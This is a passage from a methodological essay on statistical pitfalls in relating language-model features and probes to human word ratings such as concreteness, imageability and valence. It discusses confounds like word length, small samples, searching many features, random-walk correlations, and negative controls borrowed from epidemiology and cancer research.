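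The correlations allow a rough check of these explanations. The number of meaningful parts in a noun correlates at 0.64 with its length and −0.37 with its imageability. If these parts were the only link between length and imageability, the two would correlate at about −0.24 (0.64 × −0.37), two-thirds of the observed correlation. Frequency contributes almost nothing, because it correlates at only −0.01 with imageability in these nouns.

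The age at which people learn a word seems to explain the correlation between length and imageability even better. Age correlates at 0.58 with length and −0.67 with imageability, and the product, −0.39, is slightly stronger than the whole observed correlation, though the age figures cover only about half of the nouns. But children may learn some words early because those words are short and easy to picture. The product would be the same, but age would then be an effect of length and imageability and would not explain why they correlate.

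Several features of form together predict ratings much better than length alone. In *Predicting Word Concreteness and Imagery*, Charbonnier and Wartena trained a regression on concreteness ratings for 32,783 words, using only each word's possible parts of speech and whether it had one of the 200 most common endings of up to four letters. On words held back from training, the predictions correlated with the ratings at 0.604. The regression had no information about what any particular word refers to, although some endings have a meaning of their own. For example, "-ness" usually signals an abstract quality.

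Kearney, McMahon and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the concreteness effect*, found that features of a word's sound explain 25% of the variance in concreteness ratings for words with a single meaningful part. The share rose to 43% when they added words with several parts. These percentages correspond to correlations of about 0.5 and 0.66.

The lowest correlation between Kozlowski and Boutyline's axes and human ratings was just above 0.3. Features that have nothing to do with meaning can easily reach 0.3 or 0.4 on a mixed list of words. That doesn't mean form explains the weaker axes, which concern different qualities and a different set of words. Higher correlations are harder to dismiss. When Charbonnier and Wartena gave their regression word embeddings instead of endings and word class, the correlation was 0.905, and adding the endings and word class raised it only to 0.911.

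Word length tracks some ratings even more closely. Lewis and Frank (2016), in *The length of words reflects their conceptual complexity*, had people rate how complex the meanings of 499 English words are, giving "brick" as an example of a simple meaning and "engine" as a more complex one. The ratings correlated at 0.67 with the number of speech sounds in the word. The correlation was still 0.57 after accounting for frequency, and it was 0.53 among words with a single meaningful part, so neither frequency nor prefixes and suffixes can fully explain it.

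Lewis and Frank then translated the words into 79 other languages, mostly by machine, and correlated the length of each translation with the English complexity ratings. The correlation was positive in every language and averaged 0.34.

Word length may correlate with complexity ratings without a shared cause, because languages may give complex meanings longer names. People do something similar when they invent words. When Lewis and Frank asked 59 people to name unfamiliar objects, the names averaged 7.13 letters for the most complex objects and 6.60 for the simplest. But as Lewis and Frank acknowledge, people may also rate a meaning as more complex because the word for it is long. In that case, length would affect the ratings directly and would not be a meaningless feature for the complexity scale.

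Word counts also correlate with human ratings. *Uncovering Visual-Semantic Psycholinguistic Properties from the Distributional Structure of Text Embedding Space* (Wu and Bruch, 2025) proposes estimating imageability and concreteness from how tightly embeddings of image captions cluster around a word. As a naive baseline, Wu and Bruch counted how often each word appeared in the captions. In their largest collection, this count had a rank correlation of 0.34 with imageability and 0.35 with concreteness, which they call "stronger-than-expected". Their own measure reached 0.66 and 0.58 on the same captions.

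An earlier study had found no correlation between imageability and how often words appear in a general collection of English texts. Captions probably differ because people write them about things they can see, so a word's imageability raises its count, and "beach" turns up far more often than "criterion". Although both frequencies are simple counts, only the general one is close to meaningless as a measure of imageability.

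Captions also improve the clustering measure's correlation with imageability. When Wu and Bruch computed the measure from a collection of financial texts instead, the correlation fell to 0.29, lower than the correlation from counting words in captions.

### Many scales, few dimensions

The overlap between two scales limits how far a feature's correlations with them can differ. If a feature $f$ correlates at $r_{fx}$ with scale $x$, and scales $x$ and $y$ correlate at $r_{xy}$, its correlation with $y$ must lie in the range

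$$r_{fx}\,r_{xy} \pm \sqrt{(1-r_{fx}^2)(1-r_{xy}^2)}$$

Concreteness and imageability correlate at 0.91 in the Glasgow ratings. A feature that correlates with concreteness at 0.7 must therefore correlate with imageability at between 0.34 and 0.93 on the same words, whatever the feature encodes.

Charbonnier and Wartena's results show how well ratings on one scale can predict ratings on another. They trained their regression on concreteness ratings only, then compared its predictions with four sets of imagery ratings for words it had not seen. The correlations ranged from 0.68 to 0.81. People's concreteness ratings correlated with the same four sets at 0.72 to 0.86, so the regression predicted imagery nearly as well as people's concreteness ratings did. Someone who saw only the imagery results might easily conclude that the regression had learned imagery.

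The effect grows with the number of scales. In an example with 30 scales in three groups of ten, each scale correlates at 0.8 with a quality its group shares, such as general goodness, and the three shared qualities don't correlate with each other. The remaining variance in each scale is unique to that scale. The shared qualities then account for $0.8^2$, or 64%, of the variance in the ratings.

Suppose letter count correlates at 0.42 with one of the shared qualities because of word class. Its correlation with each of the ten scales in that group will be 0.42 × 0.8, or about 0.34. All ten correlations come from a single link, though a researcher who found them might think the evidence overwhelming. The same can happen with a random feature. If it correlates at 0.2 with the shared quality by chance, it will tend to correlate at around 0.16 with all ten scales, and that consistency will make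 the result look like more than luck.

Real scales overlap in this way, though probably less neatly. A classic factor analysis by the psychologist Charles Osgood and colleagues, cited in *Valence without meaning* (Gatti, Raveling and colleagues, 2024), found that valence is the most important component of word meaning. Scales for particular emotions depend heavily on valence. In ratings of invented words from *"splink" is happy and "phrouth" is scary* (Sabbatino, Troiano and colleagues, 2022), disgust correlated with both fear and sadness at around 0.6, and joy correlated with sadness at −0.68. Kozlowski and Boutyline's principal components analysis found that the semantic axes inside language models also overlap.

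None of this establishes how many dimensions underlie a given set of norms. Three may be about right for a few dozen scales that mostly concern evaluation, but Binder's 65 attributes probably need more because they cover so many details of sensation and movement.

Word length seems to lie close to one of the broad dimensions. Long words tend to be harder to picture, more complex in meaning and learned later in life. A model feature that follows length, or whatever makes words long, should therefore correlate with all of these scales to some degree. These correlations are not separate pieces of evidence that the feature encodes something people know about meanings.

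### Nonsense words and single letters

The definition of a meaningless feature assumes that changing a word's letters without changing its meaning would not change its rating. Invented words can test this assumption because they have a form but no established meaning.

People agree quite well when they rate the emotions of invented words, which they would not do if a word's form had no effect. Sabbatino and colleagues showed people sets of four words, most of them invented, and asked which they associated most and least with an emotion such as joy or fear. They then split the answers in half and correlated the two halves' scores for 272 invented words. The correlations ranged from 0.60 for surprise to 0.72 for joy and disgust, compared with 0.71 to 0.88 for real words. "Juy", "flike" and "splink" scored near the top for joy, and "phrouth" got the highest possible score for fear.

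Some of this agreement arises because the invented words resemble real ones. "Juy" looks like "joy", so people who judge it to be joyful are partly rating "joy". "Flike" contains "like", and one participant mentioned noticing familiar words inside the invented ones.

People also judge the concreteness of invented words systematically. Reilly and colleagues played 100 invented words to 60 people, told them that the words came from foreign languages, and asked whether each was something they could see, hear, smell, touch or feel. Forty-nine people said yes to "strope" and only 15 to "ipskvingem". A word's number of syllables and its resemblance to English words together explained about two-thirds of the variance in the answers. Listeners had apparently learned that abstract English words tend to be long, and applied this to words they had never heard.

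People can also supply whole meanings for invented words. *Meaning Beyond Lexicality* (de Varda, Gatti and colleagues, 2024) analysed definitions that people had made up for such words. One participant described a "sibre" as a musical instrument similar to a flute. Across 18 language models, the embedding of a definition was closer to the embedding of its own invented word than to those of others, even though the researchers had removed the word from the definition and discarded definitions that shared pieces with it. A second, preregistered study found the same. Because the measure of closeness came from the models, the result shows that the meanings that people and models derive from a word's form are related, but not how good either set of meanings is.

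The most direct comparison between letters and language models concerns valence. Waal and Cassani (2025), in *Is a cute puyfred cute?*, fitted a regression that predicted the valence ratings of more than 13,000 real words from the frequency of each of the 26 letters in a word. They then applied it unchanged to 1,500 invented words that Gatti and colleagues had asked people to rate. The predictions had a rank correlation of 0.41 with people's ratings. The same procedure with input embeddings from five language models gave correlations between 0.33 and 0.41, and the best model, Llama 3.2, matched the letter frequencies.

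Waal and Cassani also looked at 309 invented words that were at least two letter changes away from any real word, so people were less likely to be simply rating a lookalike. On these words the letters scored 0.55, higher than before, while the best model scored 0.39. Resemblance to one particular word therefore can't fully explain why letters track the ratings.

Waal and Cassani conclude that language models capture systematic links between form and valence. Their results support this, but across the full set of words, a model would need little more than spelling information to match the performance of the models they tested. The models may capture more than spelling at the extremes. Among the quarter of invented words that people rated most negative, Llama reached 0.30 and the letters alone reached 0.19, although the uncertainty intervals overlap.

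In *Evidence for systematic semantic structure in individual letters*, Zhao (2026) makes the stronger claim that each letter of the alphabet has its own profile of meaning. Zhao built 4,420 pairs of invented words that differ in one letter, such as "brev" and "brov", and had three language models rate every word on nine scales, including size, brightness and pleasantness. Of the 220 pairs of letters compared, 218 differed significantly on at least one scale. The letter "i" was associated with being small, bright and fast, and "o" with being large, dark and heavy.

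People tended to share these associations. English readers chose the models' predicted word 85.3% of the time on items picked for their strong effects, and 65.7% of the time when Zhao tested every pair of letters, where guessing would give 50%. Speakers of English, Spanish, Japanese, Mandarin and Arabic, who only heard the words, chose the predicted word 68.4% of the time on randomly drawn contrasts. The preference depended mostly on the letter rather than the rest of the word. When Zhao tested the same two letters in two different pairs of words, the results correlated at 0.83.

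Zhao's scales also overlap heavily. Across the 26 letters, size correlated with weight at 0.95 and pleasantness with roughness at −0.95. A letter's nine scores therefore represent well under nine separate meanings. Zhao recognises this and describes the profile as a position in a correlated space.

Letters are therefore not strictly meaningless in invented words. People can judge an invented word only by its form, and changing "brev" to "brov" changes how large they think the thing it names is.

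For real words, the effect of form is probably small but not zero. When Reilly and colleagues asked people to decide quickly whether spoken nouns named something they could perceive, people misjudged "professor" as abstract more often than they did concrete nouns without a suffix, and misjudged "liberty" as concrete more often than they did abstract nouns with a suffix. Yet most people rate "professor" as highly concrete in ordinary ratings. Sabbatino and colleagues found that regressions trained on the emotions of invented words did poorly on real ones, and suggest that a word's known meaning outweighs its sound. They had only 204 invented words to train on, so the regressions might have done poorly anyway. In *Finding Concept-specific Biases in Form–Meaning Associations*, Pimentel, Roark and colleagues also describe the known associations across languages as small, and give the example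 of words for "tongue", which are said to contain an "l" sound more often than chance would predict.

A control based on letters remains useful even if letters carry some meaning, because it measures how well ratings can be predicted from a word's spelling without knowing what the word refers to. Suppose a researcher claims that a model has learned which things are pleasant, and the evidence is a feature that predicts valence ratings no better than letter frequencies do. Spelling alone could produce that result, whether the letters work because of old Latin suffixes or because "i" sounds small and bright. The researcher therefore has no evidence that the feature reflects anything the model learned about the things themselves.

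An analysis that discounts everything letters can predict would be the wrong control for Zhao's claim that models share people's associations with letters, because it would discount the effect under study. A random feature or a shuffled dataset doesn't have this problem, and Zhao used a permutation test to check that the differences between letters were larger than chance would produce.

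## High correlations from small samples, search and flexible fitting

A correlation can also be high when nothing connects a feature to the ratings, not even a shared cause such as word class. This happens most easily when a study has few words, when a researcher picks the best match from many features, or when a regression has enough weights to fit almost anything. In each case, researchers can estimate how large a correlation chance alone would produce. These estimates assume that the words are independent observations, but they often aren't.

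### Correlations over six emotions

The usual 5% test asks for a correlation larger than unrelated numbers would produce one time in twenty. For $n$ words the threshold is

$$c = \frac{t}{\sqrt{n - 2 + t^2}}$$

where $t$ comes from a standard table (Student's t with $n-2$ degrees of freedom). Xie and Zhu (2026), in *Nonsense rank correlations between independent random walks*, give this formula for Spearman correlations, and it also serves for Pearson. With 751 words the threshold is 0.07, and with 45 it is 0.29. With six words, $t$ is 2.78 and the threshold is 0.81.

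*Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* (Xing, Liu and colleagues, 2026) built vectors for six emotions (anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise) in three models that accept images as well as text, using seven sources of stories, face photographs and synthetic pictures. In each of the resulting 21 sets of vectors, it correlated the first principal component with human valence ratings and the second with arousal ratings. The median correlation was 0.90 for valence and 0.58 for arousal, or 0.93 and 0.66 with a second set of human ratings.

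For six points, the chance that two unrelated, normally distributed variables correlate more strongly than $c$ in either direction has a simple form:

$$P(|r| > c) = 1 - \frac{3c - c^3}{2}$$

This gives 1.5% for a correlation of 0.90 and 23% for 0.58. The direction of a principal component is arbitrary, so Xing and colleagues flipped components where necessary to match one set of human ratings. Flipping is reasonable, but it makes negative correlations with those ratings positive, so half of all unrelated components would score above 0.35. A single arousal correlation of 0.58 could therefore easily be due to chance, but a single valence correlation of 0.90 is hard to explain that way.

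The 21 sets provide less evidence than their number suggests, because they all concern the same six emotions and their first components correlate with each other at a median of 0.78. For valence, 14 sets correlated above 0.8 with at least one of the two sets of human ratings, compared with four for arousal. The estimate that chance alone would put one or two sets above 0.8 assumes that the sets are independent. Xing and colleagues describe the 0.8 cutoff as a summary, not a significance test.

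With only six emotions, the valence result also has many other possible explanations. Suppose people rate the pleasantness of happiness at 8, surprise at 6 and the other four emotions at 2.5. A component that separated happiness from the other five emotions, without distinguishing among those five, would correlate with these ratings at 0.81. In photographs of faces, such a component might just track smiles.

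Such correlations are unstable. Among the study's 210 pairs of sets, the most negative correlation between second components was −0.92, for two models that were given the same photographs. Xing and colleagues warn against concluding that the two models order arousal in opposite ways. By the formula, about two in 210 unrelated pairs would correlate at least that strongly, which supports their warning.

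### The best of many features

Now suppose a researcher computes the correlation between the ratings and each of $m$ features, then reports the highest. *Efficient Test-based Variable Selection for High-dimensional Linear Models* (2017) gives the starting point for working out what luck would produce: the squared correlation between two unrelated normal variables follows a Beta distribution with parameters $1/2$ and $(n-2)/2$. The chance that a given feature's correlation exceeds $c$ in size therefore shrinks roughly in proportion to $(1 - c^2)^{(n-2)/2}$. About one feature in $m$ will reach the level at which this chance equals $1/m$:

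$$m\,(1 - c^2)^{(n-2)/2} = 1 \quad\Rightarrow\quad c = \sqrt{1 - m^{-2/(n-2)}}$$

Zhang (2015), in *Spherical Cap Packing Asymptotics and Rank-Extreme Detection*, proved that when $m$ is large, the best match is very unlikely to exceed this value by much. The proof assumes that the words are independent observations and the ratings are normally distributed. The features can have any distribution and can correlate with each other. Correlated features offer fewer separate chances of a match, so the best match will usually fall below the formula's value.

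| Words | 5% threshold for one feature | Best of 100 unrelated features | Best of 16,000 unrelated features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.996 |
| 45 | 0.29 | 0.44 | 0.60 |
| 751 | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.16 |
| 5,553 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.06 |

The formula slightly overestimates the best match. For 16,000 independent features, the exact median is about 0.57 with 45 words and 0.15 with 751.

How impressive a correlation is therefore depends on how the researcher found the feature. Hollowell's arousal correlation of 0.67 over 45 emotions came from the second principal component, which Hollowell did not pick from thousands of candidates, so the relevant threshold is 0.29. A search through 16,000 SAE features would have produced a correlation nearly as high by chance.

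Chlapanis and colleagues searched many SAE features and found correlations of 0.6 to 0.8 with human ratings across 751 nouns. The dictionaries they link to have about 16,000 features each, so with this many nouns the best unrelated feature should reach only about 0.16. They searched several layers, but even a million candidates would raise this only to 0.19. The search alone therefore can't explain correlations of 0.6 to 0.8, though a shared cause still could.

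A researcher can also account for the search without a formula, by repeating the whole search on shuffled data. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, looked for features that were more active when models answered introspective questions in a characteristic vocabulary than when they wrote recipes or explained car repairs. They randomly reassigned the texts to the groups 200 times and recorded the largest difference between groups for any feature in the dictionary each time. The largest difference in the real data is then compared with these 200 values. This method also accounts for overlapping features and odd distributions, but it still treats the texts as independent.

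### Nonsense correlations and related words

In 1926 the statistician Udny Yule showed that two unconnected series of numbers can correlate strongly if each value builds on the one before. He called such results "nonsense correlations". His examples included random walks, which change by a random amount at each step. A walk that drifts upward early on tends to stay high, so two walks that both drift upward will correlate strongly.

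Collecting more data does not reduce chance correlations between independent random walks. *Nonsense nonlinear correlations between independent random walks* (Zhu and Xie, 2026) traces this finding to a 1986 proof by Phillips and cites a 2017 calculation by Ernst and colleagues, which implies that Pearson correlations between long random walks have a standard deviation of about 0.49. The paper puts the standard deviation for Spearman correlations at 0.47, so using ranks barely helps. In its simulations of unrelated walks of 2,000 steps, the ordinary test had a threshold of 0.044 and classified about 95% of the pairs as related. A correct 5% threshold would have been 0.81, the same as for a sample of six independent words.

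Shuffling also gives the wrong answer, because a shuffled walk no longer drifts. Its correlations with the other walk are close to zero, which makes the original correlation look unusually strong. Zhu and Xie prove that the probability of an ordinary shuffling test giving a significant result approaches 1 as the walks get longer. According to *Permutation Testing for Dependence in Time Series* (2020), shuffling tests have exactly the intended error rate when the observations are independent draws from one distribution, but the error rate can be very different otherwise.

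A recent study of SAE features probably ran into this problem. In *Sparse Probes and Murky Physics*, Rosenfeld and Sonnewald (2026) trained an SAE with 22,528 features on one layer of Walrus, a model that predicts how fluids move. They wanted to find features that followed enstrophy, a measure of how much a fluid is swirling. They added up each feature's activity across the whole fluid at each time step of a simulation, then computed the Spearman correlation between these sums and enstrophy.

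The best feature reached a correlation of 0.85. The threshold for significance was 0.30, the 99th percentile of the correlations found after shuffling the enstrophy values 100 times. The best feature was well above this threshold, but about 10% of all the features passed it (6% according to a figure caption), when no more than about 1% would be expected to pass by chance.

Rosenfeld and Sonnewald conclude that enstrophy does not distinguish well between features. A simpler explanation for much of the excess is that successive moments in a simulation resemble each other. If enstrophy rises or falls fairly steadily as the fluid evolves, it will correlate with any feature that does the same, and shuffling removes this steady change. If both series behaved like random walks, a correlation of 0.85 would only just pass the test for a single feature, before any allowance for searching 22,528 of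 them. The actual series may drift less than random walks do. But when Rosenfeld and Sonnewald repeated the ranking, apparently with enstrophy's rate of change, the best correlation fell to 0.50, against a threshold of 0.48. Using the rate of change removes most of a slow trend, so a drop is expected if trends produced many of the original correlations.

A better comparison keeps each series in order. For brain recordings, *Modeling and Interpreting Correlations, Null Distributions and Significance Levels in Neural Tracking* (2026) recommends pairing the brain's response with the wrong stretch of the stimulus, which breaks any real connection but preserves the rhythm of both series. However, *Time Series Correlations and Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) points out that two unrelated simple trends can still pass a test that allows for ordinary dependence over time.

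Words with similar meanings, such as "joy" and "delight", have similar ratings and similar embeddings, so they are not independent observations. In an extreme case, a list of 600 words might contain 100 near-copies of each of six meanings. The ordinary threshold for a statistically significant correlation across 600 words is 0.08, but this list is effectively a sample of six, so the right threshold is 0.81. Shuffling the 600 ratings individually would give too low a threshold, because near-copies would no longer have similar ratings.

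For less extreme lists, suppose the $n$ words fall into families of $k$. Within families, the feature's values correlate at $\rho_x$ and the ratings at $\rho_y$, and nothing else connects any of them. The variance of the chance correlation is then larger than for independent words by a factor of $1 + (k-1)\rho_x\rho_y$, so the list is worth only

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (k-1)\,\rho_x\,\rho_y}$$

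independent words. With 750 nouns in families of ten and both within-family correlations at 0.7, this comes to about 139. The threshold for one feature rises from 0.07 to 0.17, and the best of 16,000 unrelated features from 0.16 to about 0.36.

That is still well short of 0.6. Luck could produce the correlations that Chlapanis and colleagues report only if their 751 nouns were equivalent to about 45 independent ones, for a correlation of 0.6, or about 21, for 0.8. The effective sample could be that small only if the nouns fell into very broad groups, for example if the features and the ratings both mainly separated concrete nouns from abstract ones. Concreteness would then be a shared cause, and would explain the correlations more convincingly than luck.

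### Fitting probes and holding out words

A probe can produce a high correlation without any search, because its weights adapt to the ratings. If a linear regression has $p$ inputs that are unrelated to the ratings of $n$ words, its average $R^2$ on those same words is

$$\frac{p}{n-1}$$

For Binder's 535 words, 20 meaningless inputs give an average $R^2$ of 0.04, and 300 give 0.56, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.75. The fit is perfect with 534 inputs, and each BERT embedding has 768 numbers. Partial least squares can overfit even more than its number of inputs suggests, because it uses the ratings to choose which combinations of the 768 numbers to keep. Penalizing large weights reduces overfitting but doesn't eliminate it.

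Fitting to more words greatly lowers the $R^2$ that meaningless inputs produce. *Words that make SENSE* (2026) maps embeddings to the eleven Lancaster scales using more than 34,000 words. With that many words, 768 meaningless inputs would give an average $R^2$ of about 0.02.

The standard remedy is to score the probe on words held out of training, often a fifth of the list at a time until every word has been held out once. A chance pattern in the training words usually won't recur in the held-out words, so fitting it no longer raises the score.

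This works only if the test words aren't used to make any other choice. For example, Tikhomirova and Wulff's procedure can give 195 embeddings of a word. If a researcher tried them all on 100 held-out words and reported the best score, luck alone could produce a correlation of up to about 0.32. The real figure would be lower because neighbouring layers are so similar. Even so, the researcher should use the training words to choose the layer, the penalty and the number of combinations, and use the test words only once.

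Researchers can hold out data even when they have very few items. To test whether emotion vectors from text and from images are arranged the same way, Xing and colleagues fitted a rotation that lined up five of the six emotions, then tested it on the sixth. They treat the fit to all six only as an optimistic description. For three of the four image sources, the rotated vector for the sixth emotion had a cosine of 0.29 to 0.53 with its counterpart, and all 27 comparisons clearly beat the same procedure with shuffled emotion labels. For the fourth source, a set of face photographs called RAF-DB, only four of nine comparisons did. The sixth emotion still had some influence on the fit, because the researchers subtracted the average over all six emotions when they built the vectors. They therefore claim only that the relationships among these six emotions carry over between text and images.

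Word lists have a similar problem on a larger scale. If a random split puts "bike" among the training words and "bicycle" among the test words, a probe can predict the rating of "bicycle" by giving it roughly the rating of "bike", simply because their embeddings are close together. This could work even with numbers that have nothing to do with concreteness or any other quality. If each family of near-synonyms were given one random number, shared by every word in the family, a flexible probe trained on "bike", "joy" and "rock" could predict the numbers for "bicycle", "delight" and "stone" far better than chance.

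A stricter test keeps each family on one side of the split, or holds out a whole category, such as training on animals and tools and testing on foods. Scores will usually drop, but this doesn't always mean the probe was relying on lookalikes, since a model might represent the concreteness of foods a little differently from that of tools. The right split depends on the claim. A random split is too easy a test of whether the model encodes concreteness itself, but it is reasonable if the aim is to estimate missing ratings for ordinary vocabulary. In that case "bicycle" is a fair test word even when "bike" is in the training set, because most new words will also have close relatives there.

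### What false-discovery methods correct

Some researchers want to list every feature related to a quality, not just the best one. If they tested 16,000 unrelated features at the 5% level, about 800 would pass by chance. False-discovery methods limit the average share of unrelated features on the list, for example to 10%.

Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, applied one of these methods, called knockoffs, to SAE features and the sentiment of movie reviews. The knockoff of a feature is an artificial copy that correlates with the other features just as the original does, but carries no information about sentiment beyond what the real features already contain. Enkhbayar fitted one regression to the real features and their knockoffs together, and scored each feature by the size of its own weight minus the size of its knockoff's weight:

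$$W_j = |\beta_j| - |\tilde\beta_j|$$

If a feature adds no information about sentiment to the regression, it and its knockoff are interchangeable, and its score $W_j$ is as likely to be negative as positive. The number of features with scores below $-t$ therefore estimates how many useless features have scores above $t$. The method picks the lowest threshold $t$ at which one plus that estimate is at most 10% of the number of features with scores above $t$.

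Enkhbayar took the 512 most active of 32,768 features from a layer of Pythia-70M, a small language model, and tested them on 4,096 review texts. The threshold was 0.158, and 129 features passed. The method's rule implies that at most 11 features scored below −0.158.

This improves on listing every feature that correlates with sentiment, because it accounts for the number of features tested and the correlations among them. But the guarantee depends on its assumptions. Enkhbayar generated the knockoffs as if the features followed a normal distribution, which is a rough approximation for features that are often zero. The method also treats the texts as independent. A regression using the features classified 77.4% of the texts correctly, but it was trained on those same texts, so the figure doesn't show how well the features would classify new reviews.

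The analysis does not establish either part of Enkhbayar's conclusion that about a quarter of the 512 features genuinely encode sentiment and that the rest are noise or spurious correlations. A feature can be left out because the sample was too small, or because another feature carries the same information and receives the weight in the regression. A feature can be selected because of any real association with the label, whatever causes it. In the nouns that Reilly and colleagues studied, a feature that tracked word length would count as a true discovery for imageability, unless other features in the analysis already accounted for the association.

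## How meaningless controls are built and what each one tests

A meaningless control measures chance correlations instead of calculating them from formulas. The researcher puts a feature that lacks the claimed meaning through the same analysis as the real feature and sees how high it scores. The comparison is fair only if the control shares every other property that could raise the real feature's score. For example, if a supposed concreteness feature might correlate with human ratings because of word class, a control unrelated to word class won't reveal the problem.

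### Negative controls in other fields

Epidemiologists call this kind of comparison a negative control. Bots, Schultze and colleagues (2026), in *Negative controls and how to use them*, credit Lipsitch and colleagues' 2010 paper with popularizing the term in epidemiology. The idea came from laboratories, where experimenters repeat a procedure without its active ingredient, so any effect that still appears must have another cause. Under Lipsitch's definition, a negative control must have no causal link to the variable it is compared with but be open to the same biases as the variable it replaces.

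*Double Negative Control Inference in Test-Negative Design Studies of Vaccine Effectiveness* describes an example in which older people vaccinated against flu went to hospital less often during the flu season than unvaccinated ones. The difference was virtually the same before the season, when the vaccine could have prevented very little. This was probably because healthier people were more likely to get vaccinated.

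That study replaced the outcome (hospital stays during the flu season) with one the vaccine could not affect. Similarly, researchers studying word ratings can replace the concreteness ratings with invented ones or with ratings of a different property. They can also replace the supposed cause, the model's feature, with random numbers or letter counts. Random numbers have no link to concreteness, but they fail the condition about biases because they can't vary with word class or frequency as a model feature can.

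Nobody can verify that a control shares all the relevant biases, so researchers need to argue that it does. Bots and colleagues cite a review of 184 papers, of which only 4.3% explained why the control should share the biases of the variable it replaced, and 43.5% did not specify which type of bias the control was meant to address.

A control may show no association even when there is bias, because the sample is too small or because two biases cancel out. Penning de Vries and Groenwold (2023), in *Negative controls*, warn that a control can also show an association caused by a bias that affects only the control. Letter count might show such an association with Lewis and Frank's complexity scale.

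Schuemie and colleagues developed a different approach, which uses many negative controls (37 and 67 in their first two applications) to estimate the sizes of the associations that bias tends to produce. A real association then has to stand out from the distribution of those sizes rather than from zero. According to Bots and colleagues, this reduces false alarms but misses more real associations.

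Some cancer studies use "signatures", sets of genes whose activity changes with some biological mechanism. When a signature predicted how long patients survived, researchers often concluded that the mechanism mattered in human cancer. In *Most Random Gene Expression Signatures Are Significantly Associated with Breast Cancer Outcome*, Venet, Dumont and Detours (2011) tested three signatures with no plausible connection to cancer, including one from the effects of laughter after a meal and another from socially defeated mice. All three predicted survival in data from 295 patients.

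They then compared each of 47 published breast cancer signatures with 1,000 random sets of the same number of genes. Twenty-eight of the 47 did not predict survival significantly better than the random sets, and 11 did worse than the median random set. More than 90% of random sets with over 100 genes significantly predicted survival by the ordinary test.

The shared cause was proliferation, or how actively the cells in a tumour were dividing. Venet and colleagues built an index of proliferation from 131 genes and found that 58% of all the genes they had measured correlated with it, so almost any large set of genes contained information about it. Adjusting the data for this index removed most of the signatures' predictive power, but adjusting for it after shuffling its values among the patients did not, so the adjustment itself hadn't damaged the data. Deleting known cell-division genes from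 one signature did not solve the problem, because the remaining genes still correlated with proliferation. Deleting the units in a language model that respond most to word length might fail for the same reason.

*A Tumor initiating cell-enriched prognostic signature for HER2+:ERα− breast cancer* (2013) objects that the three unrelated signatures predicted survival only weakly and in one group of patients, and that Venet and colleagues counted associations in either direction. The objection about direction is a good one, since specifying the direction in advance excludes half of all chance results. But these objections do little to weaken the comparison of the 47 published signatures with random sets. Venet and colleagues scored both in the same way, and when they repeated the analysis on a second group of patients, at most 31% of the published signatures beat the top 5% of random sets.

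Economists have a similar problem with persistence studies, which explain present-day differences between places by their distant past. Kelly (2019), in *The standard errors of persistence*, replaced the main historical variable in 27 of these studies with spatial noise, which is random values that are similar in neighbouring places. In most of the studies, the regression commonly fitted better with the noise than with the historical variable. When Kelly replaced the modern outcome with noise instead, the historical variable could still predict it at high levels of significance. To illustrate, Kelly generated two unrelated noise series and suggested labelling one as deaths in the Thirty Years' War and the other as present-day income.

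Noise used as a control has to resemble the variable it replaces. In *Persistence, randomization, and spatial noise*, Kelly gave the noise the same estimated spatial structure as the original variable, and few of twenty studies did substantially better than the noise. Conley and Kelly (2024), in *The Standard Errors of Persistence*, later developed two formal tests, one replacing the historical variable with noise and the other replacing the outcome. Ordinary random numbers would have been much easier to beat, because they don't vary smoothly across a map. Near-synonyms tend to have similar values, as nearby places do, and many controls on word ratings ignore this.

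### Random numbers, shuffled ratings and random directions

In the least demanding control, the researcher gives every word a random number, correlates these numbers with the ratings, and repeats this perhaps a thousand times. The results show how large a correlation chance alone produces for a single feature on that word list. If the real feature was found by searching through many candidates, each repeat should run the same search on random features. For a probe, the researcher replaces each word's whole embedding with equally many random numbers (768 for a 768-dimensional embedding), which shows how well the probe can fit the ratings through flexibility alone. This control doesn't test whether some other property of the words affects both the feature and the ratings.

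Shuffling the ratings among the words is slightly stricter, because it keeps the real ratings and feature values. Taste ratings remain skewed, overlapping features still overlap, and only the pairing of words with ratings is lost. The control therefore rules out chance under the study's actual conditions, although it overstates the evidence when many words are near-copies of each other. It doesn't rule out shared causes. Shuffling concreteness ratings also breaks their link with word length, so a feature that only tracks length will easily correlate more strongly with the real ratings than with the shuffled ones.

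The choice of what to shuffle also matters. In *SCRIBE*, Kolling, Moussa and colleagues (2026) had four language models rate Binder's 535 words on all 65 attributes and averaged the answers. The averages correlated with human ratings at 0.77, far higher than in 1,000 shuffled versions. Kolling and colleagues describe shuffling the pairs of words and attributes, so that a taste rating for "egg" could replace a motion rating for "bus". This erases the differences in average rating between attributes, which probably explain the 0.20 that Chersoni and colleagues got from random vectors. Shuffling whole words, so that "bus" gets all 65 of the ratings for "egg", would preserve those differences and make the control stricter. A correlation of 0.77 would almost certainly still exceed the shuffled results, but a weak one might not.

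A random direction is a better control for a semantic axis, or for any other feature that is a direction in the model's space. The researcher draws a random number for each dimension of the embedding, treats the resulting vector as an axis and projects the words onto it. Researchers often give the random direction the same length as the real one. Length matters for steering, where it determines how much the model's activations change, but it doesn't affect a correlation, which stays the same if every score is doubled.

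Random directions can correlate with ratings much more strongly than random numbers do, because they pick up whatever the embeddings mainly encode. Suppose half of the variance in a model's embeddings lies along one main direction, which correlates with concreteness at 0.6. The other half is spread thinly over hundreds of directions unrelated to concreteness. If $z$ is the random direction's component along the main direction, drawn from a standard normal distribution, then the words' scores correlate with concreteness at about

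$$0.6 \times \frac{z}{\sqrt{z^2 + 1}}$$

The median absolute value of $z$ is 0.67, so half of all random directions have a correlation with concreteness of at least 0.34 in absolute value. When random numbers are assigned to 5,000 words, their correlation with concreteness rarely exceeds 0.03 in absolute value.

A feature that correlates with human ratings more strongly than random directions do is unusual among directions in that model, but it may still encode something other than the claimed quality. The closest counterpart to Venet and colleagues' random gene sets is an axis built from randomly chosen words, with as many word pairs as the real axis. This axis is probably harder to outperform than a random direction, because differences between real words tend to lie along the directions in which the embeddings vary most.

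A random direction can also carry information. The random gene sets predicted survival because they reflected proliferation. *Significant random signatures reveals new biomarker for breast cancer* (2019) starts from 48,000 random sets and tries to extract biologically relevant genes from those that predicted survival. Similarly, if random directions in a model correlate with concreteness, the model may well contain a lot of information about concreteness or something close to it, but the researcher no longer has evidence that one particular axis is special.

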